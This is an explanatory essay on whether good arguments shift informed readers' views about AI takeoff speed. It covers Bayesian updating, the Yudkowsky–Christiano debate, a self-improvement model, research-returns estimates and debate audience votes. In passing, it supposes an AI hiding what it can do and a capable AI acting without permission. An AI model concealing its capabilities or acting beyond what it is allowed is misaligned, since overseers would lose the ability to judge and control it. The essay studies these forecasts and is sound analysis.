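# Can good arguments change informed readers' views on AI takeoff?

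## What is AI takeoff, and what exactly is claimed about arguments over it?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about how long it would last. In a fast takeoff, the world looks more or less ordinary until a system appears that far outstrips people. In a slow takeoff, AI has large and growing effects for years before such a system appears. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this before thousands of blog readers in 2008. Hanson expected gradual change over decades, while Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradual side and debated Yudkowsky at the end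 of 2021.

People often say that good arguments do not settle the dispute over AI takeoff, and that someone who reads the best case for each side finishes with the opinion they started with. This can mean several things, some of which could be true while others are false. A few definitions and one piece of arithmetic help to separate them.

### Measuring takeoff

The classic definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), measures takeoff by the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. The research group AI Impacts lists his categories: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that both end points are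 hard to pin down. She prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials or robotics, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, and stated the claim in a form that people could check afterwards. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% growth a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean the world economy growing several times faster than it does today, and on Bostrom's scale it would count as moderate. Cotra likewise points out that her "slow"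 view still goes from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years.

AI could develop steadily and still fail Christiano's test, according to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, because AI is a tiny part of the economy until late in the process. Suppose the rest of the economy stands still at 100 units and AI output quadruples every year from almost nothing. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 50, since the total then goes from 150 to 300. Four years earlier AI output was about 0.2, so the whole economy had grown by only half since then. The test counts this as a fast takeoff, although AI output never jumped. Yudkowsky objects for a different reason. He-argues that little may show up in output beforehand, because regulators may keep useful AI off the market or an AI may hide what it can do.

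Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses yet another measure, the time AI takes to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. The same history could be fast on one of these measures and slow on another, so two people who seem to disagree about takeoff may only be using different measures. A debate that reveals this can end the apparent disagreement without changing what either person expects.

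Some people expect no takeoff at all. Cotra suspects that this is true of most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival, and that they expect automated research to speed up science modestly or merely keep it from slowing down. A survey that offers only "fast" and "slow" as answers omits their view.

Takeoff speed matters mostly because it affects how much warning people get. If takeoff is slow, people will see that something enormous is under way before the situation becomes desperate. They can test systems slightly below human level, learn from failures and involve governments, though many companies and states will have conflicting aims. If takeoff is fast, powerful AI may arrive while most people still think it is decades away. Methods for controlling it would then have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever has the first system may be the only one with such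 a system. Cotra adds that if technology advances fast enough, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have more reason to work on steering governments and companies, while those who expect a fast one have more reason to work on the technical problem now.

### How evidence moves a probability

Opinions about takeoff are usually stated as probabilities, and there is an exact rule for how new information should change a probability. The *prior* is the probability a person gives a claim before taking in something new, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the new observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds:

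posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives fast takeoff a 25% probability, then sees evidence that is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't (a likelihood ratio of 2). The reader's odds rise from 1:3 to 2:3, which is a probability of 40%. Counting possible worlds gives the same result. Out of 100 worlds, 25 have a fast takeoff and 75 do not. If the evidence appears in 60% of the fast worlds and 30% of the others, it appears in 15 fast worlds and 22.5 others, and 15 out of 37.5 is 40%.

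A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however vivid the material. A ratio below 1 pushes the other way. If the same reader next meets independent evidence with a ratio of one half, the odds return to 1:3 and the reader is back at 25%. This person has finished where they started and has given both sides full weight. An unchanged number is therefore poor evidence of a closed mind. (Whether a bare argument, one that brings no new observation, can have a likelihood ratio at all is a harder question.)

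Readers can also change their views without coming to agree. If a second reader, who starts at 75%, sees the first piece of evidence, their odds go from 3:1 to 6:1, or about 86%. Both readers have moved towards fast takeoff by the correct amount, but the gap between them has only shrunk from 50 percentage points to about 46. *Convergence* means a narrowing of the gap between two people's or groups' probabilities, whichever of them moves, and here there is hardly any. Moving the first reader to where the second began would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9.

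### Speed, arrival date and catastrophe

Takeoff speed is a length of time, and the arrival of powerful AI is a date. A third quantity, the probability of *existential catastrophe*, is the chance of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Two of Christiano's estimates show how easy it is to confuse these quantities. Around the time of his debate with Yudkowsky, he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nothing slowed development. The first estimate is about speed and the second is about a date. They are connected, because such an early arrival would leave little time for a four-year doubling of world output first, so his 2018 position can't be assumed to be his current one.

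The date AGI arrives and the speed of takeoff can vary independently. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for early arrival with a gradual takeoff. Cotra thinks many people who are calm about AI hold a version of this view, in which AGI comes very soon but the world is transformed much later. The word "timelines" is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may be timing, including a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, the moment after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death.

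Some questions combine date and speed, which hides what people disagree about. The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo recently discussed whether an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. Someone could give a low probability because they expect the explosion in 2035 or because they expect none. Much of the gap here may be about dates, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

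Catastrophe is less closely tied to takeoff speed than either of the other two questions. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith writes that he has come to doubt that safety discussions should focus on the intelligence explosion. Suppose a reader thinks catastrophe has a 30% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance otherwise. If they give fast takeoff a 25% chance, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10%, or 15%. If they then move to 40% for fast takeoff, as in the worked case above, the overall chance rises to 18%, so a substantial change of mind about takeoff adds only three percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. It would add nothing for a reader who thinks both kinds of takeoff equally dangerous, and one commenter on the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate found the slow version, if anything, more frightening.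 A person can also become much less worried about catastrophe after hearing that AI is easier to control than they thought, without revising their view of takeoff.

This matters because much of the available research is about catastrophe. For example, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* describes the Munk Debate of June 2023, where the audience voted before and after on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, but not on how fast takeoff would be. Such results are evidence about whether arguments over AI's future change people's views, but only indirect evidence about arguments over takeoff.

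### Three claims in one remark

An *informed reader* is someone who already knew the main arguments on both sides before the reading or debate. A *coherent case* is a set of claims that support each other, fit the known facts and do not contradict each other.

The remark that arguments settle nothing then breaks up as follows.

- The descriptive claim: informed readers who take in strong cases for fast and for slow takeoff do not change their probabilities.
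- The explanatory claim: they do not change them because both cases are coherent.
- The normative claim: reasoning alone cannot, or should not, bring experts to agree.

The closest thing to a first-hand statement of the descriptive claim is journalist Sigal Samuel's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She read a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and found much of it compelling. She then read writers who regard AI as a normal technology and found them compelling too. She compares this to the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, and concludes that she was facing two worldviews, each with its own assumptions, methods and values. Her account supports the claim less than it seems to, because her view did change several times, though she had trouble weighing the two views against each other. She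 is also only one reader, and she wrote mainly about catastrophe rather than takeoff.

Her conclusion is closer to the explanatory claim, which others have made more generally. According to the Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, the evidence about AI fits more than one conclusion, and people decide between them based on philosophy, political intuition or sometimes tribal identity. The role of tribal identity fits poorly with the explanatory claim, because if group loyalty keeps people from changing their views, the coherence of their case may have little to do with it.

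Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, offer the most developed account. They ask whether AGI will transform society, leaving aside whether the result would be good or bad, and trace the disagreement to three questions. These are whether non-biological intelligence is possible and anyone could recognise it, how long a stretch of history a forecaster should use, and whether innovations will outrun, keep level with or fall behind the bottlenecks that hold technology back. They hold that none of the proposed answers can be scientifically proven. That seems too strong for the bottleneck question, the closest of the three to takeoff speed, because growth rates can be observed once they happen. Fisher and Severini studied what people have written and did not test readers, so their work is much more useful for locating the disagreement than for explaining why a particular person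 doesn't change their mind.

They come close to making the normative claim when they write that these questions may never be fully answerable. But they also want more philosophers, historians and political theorists to join the debate, which suggests they think argument can have some effect.

None of the three claims implies the next. For example, readers might keep their views because their friends and employers share them. The descriptive claim would then be true, but the explanatory claim would be false, and the readers would be at fault for not changing their minds.

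Different findings would count against each claim. The descriptive claim fails if a good share of informed readers change their numerical estimates after seeing an argument, by more than their estimates vary when they have been shown nothing, and the change lasts. Group averages can't settle this, because the average stays the same if ten people raise their estimates and ten lower theirs by the same amount. Changes in newcomers' estimates don't count either, because newcomers are learning the arguments for the first time.

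Evidence that people keep their views for some reason other than coherence would count against the explanatory claim. If someone points out a contradiction in a case, or one of its predictions fails, and its holders don't change their minds, then coherence was not why they held it. It would also count against the claim if unmoved readers could not state the other side's case correctly. The reasoning also has a gap, because a coherent case can still be improbable. A false alibi can be perfectly consistent, and a jury still has to judge how likely it is.

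The normative claim needs two kinds of test, one for "cannot" and one for "should not". A single well-documented case in which experts' views converged on a comparable question through argument, before any new data arrived, would refute "cannot". Surveys of what experts do would not refute "should not", because it is a claim about rationality. A proof that rational people who share all their evidence must end up with the same probability would refute it, provided the proof's assumptions fit real experts.

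## How can the cases for fast and for slow takeoff both be coherent?

Researchers who expect a fast takeoff and those who expect a slow one accept the same record of AI progress so far, and most of them expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI. They disagree about what happens after that, and both cases can be coherent because nobody has observed it. The arguments have become more precise since 2008, and part of the disagreement now depends on a number that researchers have tried to measure.

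### The argument from earlier inventions

In 2008, Hanson based his case on how technology usually develops. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to arrive as industry did, through many people improving many devices over decades. Each device gave others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and there was no single moment when the world industrialised. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. That looks less likely now because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, but his argument about gradual invention doesn't depend on it.

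Christiano's version is more general. If people can build a technology this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and if the technology is very valuable, the slightly worse one is valuable too. So before an AI transforms the world, weaker AIs should already have changed it a good deal, and their effects should show up in economic output. This is why his test is whether output doubles over four years before it doubles over one.

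Yudkowsky answers that some inventions have no useful weaker form. A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first plane that could fly at all, not by building one with four times the wingspan of the last failure. He expected transformative AI to come from a discovery of this kind rather than from a larger version of the language models of 2021.

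### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. Chimpanzees had little more effect on the world than monkeys did, whereas humans took it over. About seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution, which is equivalent to about one year of the history of AI since the 1950s. A chimpanzee-level AI could not double world output, so an AI that went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year would produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The essay calls the conversion between timescales forced, and it is, but the sudden change in what brains could do still needs some explanation.

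Christiano admits that the example is awkward for him. He argues that chimpanzees were not selected for doing science or designing tools, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both went unused for millions of years. He compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales shoot up overnight when it finally opens one. AI companies, by contrast, work directly on usefulness. If a simple change makes a product ten times better, somebody will make that change, so no large store of unused ability can build up.

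Yudkowsky replies that evolution selected brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and that the general ability people later used to build nuclear plants came as a by-product. He grants that progress should look somewhat different when engineers aim at generality, but he sees no reason to be confident that it will be smooth.

Christiano's reply greatly weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, and the essay's author came to the same view. But the reply has a weak point, which the writer Gwern raised in the discussion that followed the debate. In 2021 developers trained language models mainly to predict text, and they could measure improvement in prediction precisely without knowing which abilities it would bring. A model's prediction error can fall smoothly while its usefulness jumps, and nobody could have said in advance at what level of error interesting behaviour would begin.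 Christiano offered to forecast other measures instead, such as revenue or the jobs AI does, and expected gradual change in those too. Yudkowsky did not think such measures would capture the important abilities in time.

### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky relies most on an argument about AI that improves AI. For a long time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. If the engineers had thought a million times faster, they would have got through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if the next doubling still took them a year and a half. If progress depended only on thinking, it would take about 47 seconds. Past growth curves record what people achieved at human speed, so on this view they are a poor guide to a time when the researchers themselves are getting faster and better.

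Christiano agrees that AI will speed up AI research and that growth may eventually run away, but he denies that this implies a jump. He argues that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, and before that, AI that helps slightly.

Yudkowsky objects with an analogy to nuclear chain reactions, where a tiny difference in design can produce a huge difference in the result. The multiplication factor of a chain reaction is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. He adds that "before" might mean a month before, which would give nobody time to react.

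The essay's author thinks Christiano would answer by treating research as a mixture of human and AI labour. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs fewer human hours. Just before AI can do research without humans, each breakthrough will already need almost no human hours, so the last step makes little difference. Yudkowsky could object that no AI can do two-thirds of the work of research, because research requires a fully general mind.

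Recent figures count against that objection. According to reports from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research and development that AI carried out while people supervised it only in broad terms was 1% in March 2026 and 26% by August. So AI now does part of the research, as Christiano expected. But a rise of 25 percentage points in five months also fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that the intermediate stage could be short. Even if AI does more of the work, progress might speed up very little if people remain the bottleneck.

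### A toy model

A small model shows why both sides can accept the same history. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *R* the total research done so far, and suppose that

*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. If total research doubles, software quality rises by a factor of 2^*r*. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, so that better software means faster research:

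d*R*/d*t* = *S*

With *r* = 1.2, doubling *S* requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the researchers are now twice as fast, so each doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long as the last. With *r* = 0.8, the factor is 2.38, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

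| *r* | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months | 6.3 years |

If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. The software still improves if *r* is below 1, but more and more slowly. This threshold resembles the one in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, though the acceleration above it is more gradual. Even with *r* = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes six years if the first doubling takes a year. A takeoff within weeks would need a much higher *r* or a much shorter first doubling.

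While people do the research, however, steady growth in research effort produces steady improvement in software, whatever the value of *r*. For example, software improvement of 20% a year fits *r* = 1.2 if research effort grew by about 16% a year, and *r* = 0.8 if it grew by about 26%. We therefore can't tell from a smooth record whether to expect an explosion or a fizzle unless somebody has also measured research effort accurately.

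### Estimates of *r*, and the problem of compute

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the number of published papers with improvements in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large and the range extends below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these central levels after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

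Other estimates are lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Erdil and colleagues found an *r* of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above that estimate, so the chess data do not rule it out. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, draws on the same research but treats a value of about 1.25, which is above the threshold, as typical of several kinds of software.

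The data are weak as well as sparse. Counting papers within one field leaves out ideas borrowed from others. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's staff numbers and its spending on compute, the computing power used to train and test AI, with compute given two-thirds of the weight. On their figures, research inputs grew at a continuous rate of about 115% a year and software efficiency at about 110%, which puts *r* just under 1.

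Compute may also be a bottleneck. Researchers have to run experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it replaces them easily, explosive growth from software alone is possible. If it is a poor substitute, adding researchers raises output only up to a ceiling, and an explosion would require returns to software quality so strong that a constant number of human researchers could have set one off unaided.

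Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which a shortage of compute slows progress without stopping it. They find that every estimate of *r* should then be cut to about a third, so their own range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6. This assumption affects *r* more than the whole spread of the original estimates does. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on it mixed. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, a software explosion looks impossible. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but these may show little about what works at the largest scales.

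A person who expects fast takeoff can assume that small experiments will be enough, and a person who expects slow takeoff can assume that they won't, without contradicting the data. Some forecasts take such a judgement as an input. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that automated research would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% for ten years, but one of its model's inputs is a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all.

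Experiments could narrow this part of the dispute, unlike the argument about chimpanzees. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. That would not address other obstacles to a fast takeoff, such as tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that last three months or more.

### From capable AI to a changed world

In 2025 two papers restated the dispute for a wider audience. "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario with specific dates. As 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes it, AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 and a loop of self-improvement follows. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes the steps in more detail. The scenario extends recent trends in compute, algorithms and test scores as straight lines, which lead by March 2027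 to an AI that programs better than any person and works 30 times as fast. Such systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The United States and China then race each other, and both set up special economic zones where the usual rules do not slow the use of AI.

"AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, starts from how AI is used rather than what it can do. They accept that recent progress is real and do not rule out superintelligence in the long run. But they argue that an invention changes an economy only when firms reorganise around it, which took decades with electricity. They also expect that people will be needed to check AI's work, because it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. In their view, capability does not automatically bring power, since institutions decide who may use a system and for what.

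Lifland and Kapoor debated the two papers in May 2025. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's picture was plausible but thought continued rapid progress much more likely. He expected AI to need human checkers only briefly, until it became better at checking too. They agreed that AGI would not come overnight, that companies should be more open about what their models can do, and that governments should prepare for shocks to employment.

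The two papers are partly about different settings. Diffusion is slow in hospitals, courts and factories, where a new tool has to satisfy regulators and fit existing work. An AI company can use a better model in its own research almost at once. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect a delay before AI changes the wider economy, but a much weaker reason to expect that AI research won't accelerate. To rule out that acceleration, Narayanan and Kapoor need an additional argument, such as the compute bottleneck or a low *r*.

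Slow diffusion can even support the case for fast takeoff. Yudkowsky argued that regulators may keep useful AI off the market to explain why economic output would show little effect before the world ends. Narayanan and Kapoor use much the same obstacle to argue that change will take decades. The obstacle fits both views because Yudkowsky assumes that a sufficiently capable AI could act without waiting for permission, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep control.

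### Choosing what to compare AI with

Both sides also argue from a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new one is. Yudkowsky's includes nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, which suddenly surpassed earlier Go programs. Christiano's includes the agricultural and industrial revolutions, ships, computers and chess programs, which improved steadily. Narayanan and Kapoor add electricity and the internet. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with another example.

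The same example can count as a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on the measure. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, a minor journal would report some progress on a test in the year it went from 5 to 15, and society would be transformed in the year it went from 66 to 200. The growth rate would be the same in both years, so a gradualist could cite this history as easily as someone who expects a jump.

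To justify its choice of analogies, each side needs a reason that also applies to cases nobody has looked at yet. Christiano offers one when he says AlphaGo was a surprise because few people had been investing in Go programs, so nobody had made the intermediate improvements. If he is right, such surprises should become rarer as investment in AI grows. Yudkowsky concluded as early as 2013 that analogies conflict too much to settle the matter and that people should reason about the mechanism directly. But he has continued to use analogies, and an argument from mechanism still needs values for quantities like *r*.

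Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their views into different forecasts for the near future. Christiano expects steady growth, and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until a sudden end, so the world may look the same under either view for years. Some months after their debate, they found one question on which their forecasts differed: how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. That question was only loosely connected to takeoff.

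### Where opposed arguments part

Individual debates show where two people disagree, but they may not be typical. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared arguments on a much larger scale, using episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the reasoning into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did each step separately, and a third weighed their answers and made the final decision.

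On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and her co-authors paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs as inconsistent. They then looked for the premises that clashed and identified the *roots*, the clashes that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

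| Kind of claim | Share of roots | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | about 4% | about 6% |

The expected share is how common each kind of premise was in the arguments. This makes the shortage of factual disputes look more surprising than it is, since speakers choose many facts because nobody disputes them. The shares of the roots are more informative. Two-thirds of the disagreements began over how something works or what will happen, and only about a ninth over values.

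One of their examples compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models found seven clashes between the two men's views, three of which were roots. One root was whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four of the other clashes depended on it. Tracing this pair's disagreement to its source therefore leads to the disputed takeoff forecast, with no further premise that could settle it.

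The study has several weaknesses as evidence about takeoff. Its two sides are optimists and pessimists about human survival, and many optimists doubted that superintelligence was coming soon. Only two speakers argued that physical and infrastructural limits would prevent a fast takeoff, so the podcast included little of the technical dispute over compute. A single host chose the guests, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be why they hold a view. The 7,526 pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so they are far from independent. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and still found an excess of causal disputes and forecasts.

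The coding is less certain. Human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that review did not cover the comparison of pairs. In the comparisons on existential risk, the two working models found the same clash about 74% of the time and placed it in exactly the same premises about 60% of the time. The broad pattern is probably sound, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

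### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Another way to locate disagreement is to survey forecasters. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave each scenario a probability and forecast the American economy under each. They also gave ranges for their forecasts, overall and for the rapid scenario. These answers let Karger and colleagues divide the total spread in the forecasts into parts.

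About 84% of the spread in economists' forecasts of economic growth in 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would occur. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI and much less about how soon it will come. They contrast this with Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute was about AI, not economics.

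The result depends heavily on how little growth these economists expect from AI. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% growth under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, going from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress instead meant growth of 30% a year, as some researchers have suggested, the same change in probability would raise it by three to four points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect enormous effects, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed.

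As Karger and colleagues acknowledge, two people may picture different machines when they imagine the "rapid" progress scenario, so some of what looks like disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Hardly any of these economists expect a takeoff in Christiano's sense. Even his slow version requires growth of about 19% a year, while their median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress is 3.5%. Their views are much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Christiano's or Yudkowsky's, and they disagree with one another mostly about how quickly an economy can absorb machines that already work.

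## Do people who hear both sides change their estimates?

Few researchers have recorded people's views on AI's future both before and after they encountered the arguments. The survey closest to the takeoff dispute is a small one by Rafael Harth, who asked readers of the 2021 dialogue between Christiano and Yudkowsky where they stood before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). Among the 35 people who replied, the median rose from 5 to 7 and the mean from 5.2 to 6.06.

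### Readers of the 2021 dialogue

Most of these people were probably informed readers. The dialogue was the third in a series of long conversations, and Harth posted his survey in the comments underneath, where few newcomers would have found it. His result is therefore weak evidence against the descriptive claim.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. With 35 replies, the median is the 18th answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest. If few answers are near the middle of the scale, a handful of people crossing it can shift the median by two points even if nobody else changes their answer. The mean rose by 0.86, about a tenth of the scale.

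Because the survey appeared below the dialogue, most respondents probably gave both ratings after reading and had to remember their earlier opinion. They also chose to take part, and Harth had no comparison group. His scale measured agreement with one man or the other, so a reader could have moved towards Yudkowsky on a side issue without changing their probability of a fast takeoff. One respondent wrote that the dialogue had confused them too much to change their view.

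Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky made many arguments while Christiano made almost none, because Christiano was trying to describe both positions precisely enough to find a bet. Readers may have moved towards Yudkowsky partly because of this imbalance.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, moved the same way. One of its questions matched Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that it stood at 69%, after falling about four points following the debate. If it fell from 73% to 69%, the odds of a slow takeoff went from about 2.7:1 to 2.2:1, a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. If the debate caused the drop, the forecasters as a group treated it as weak evidence. This is the only one of these measurements that gives a probability for slow takeoff itself. But nobody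 knows how many of the forecasters had read the debate, or whether they were reacting to some other event.

Alexander's verdict on who won was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", meaning that most forecasters still expected a slow takeoff but estimates had moved towards Yudkowsky's view. "Paul absolutely" holds only for Metaculus, since Harth's respondents finished with a median of 7, well on Yudkowsky's side.

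### Votes at public debates

Ten years earlier, Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated takeoff at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson (2011) reported in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards.

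Hanson gave this victory little weight because he thinks contrarians usually win such debates. Another reason for caution is that 85 people voted the first time and only 65 the second. If 13 of Yudkowsky's supporters and seven of Hanson's had not voted again, the result would have been the same without anyone changing sides. Some of the missing 20 may instead have become undecided, which would be a real change of mind.

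The Munk Debate of June 2023 had a much more careful format, and it gave both sides equal time more clearly than any other event or text that anyone has measured. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and four closing statements.

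Before Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that the first figure announced for agreement after the debate was 61%, which the organisers later corrected to 64%. The official result, on the debate's page, is a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The essay also reports a count of the raised hands visible behind the stage, which was almost tied, so the swing in the hall may have been larger.

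In a summary of press coverage, Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The votes don't show this, because three points is only the net change. If the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched sides and produced these totals. For example, if one in ten on each side had switched, the majority would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, moving the vote from 67–33 to about 64–36, which matches the actual result. When both sides are equally persuasive, the side that starts ahead loses more people because it has more to lose. This may also be why contrarians tend to win.

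A yes-or-no vote also misses changes of degree. Someone who went from 90% sure of the threat to 55% would have voted the same way twice. So although the Munk Debate had a balanced format, its votes don't show how many people changed their estimates.

### The Harvard event

The best record of individual changes in estimates comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

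In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared attendees' anonymous survey answers from before and after the event. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the likelihood that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 of them.

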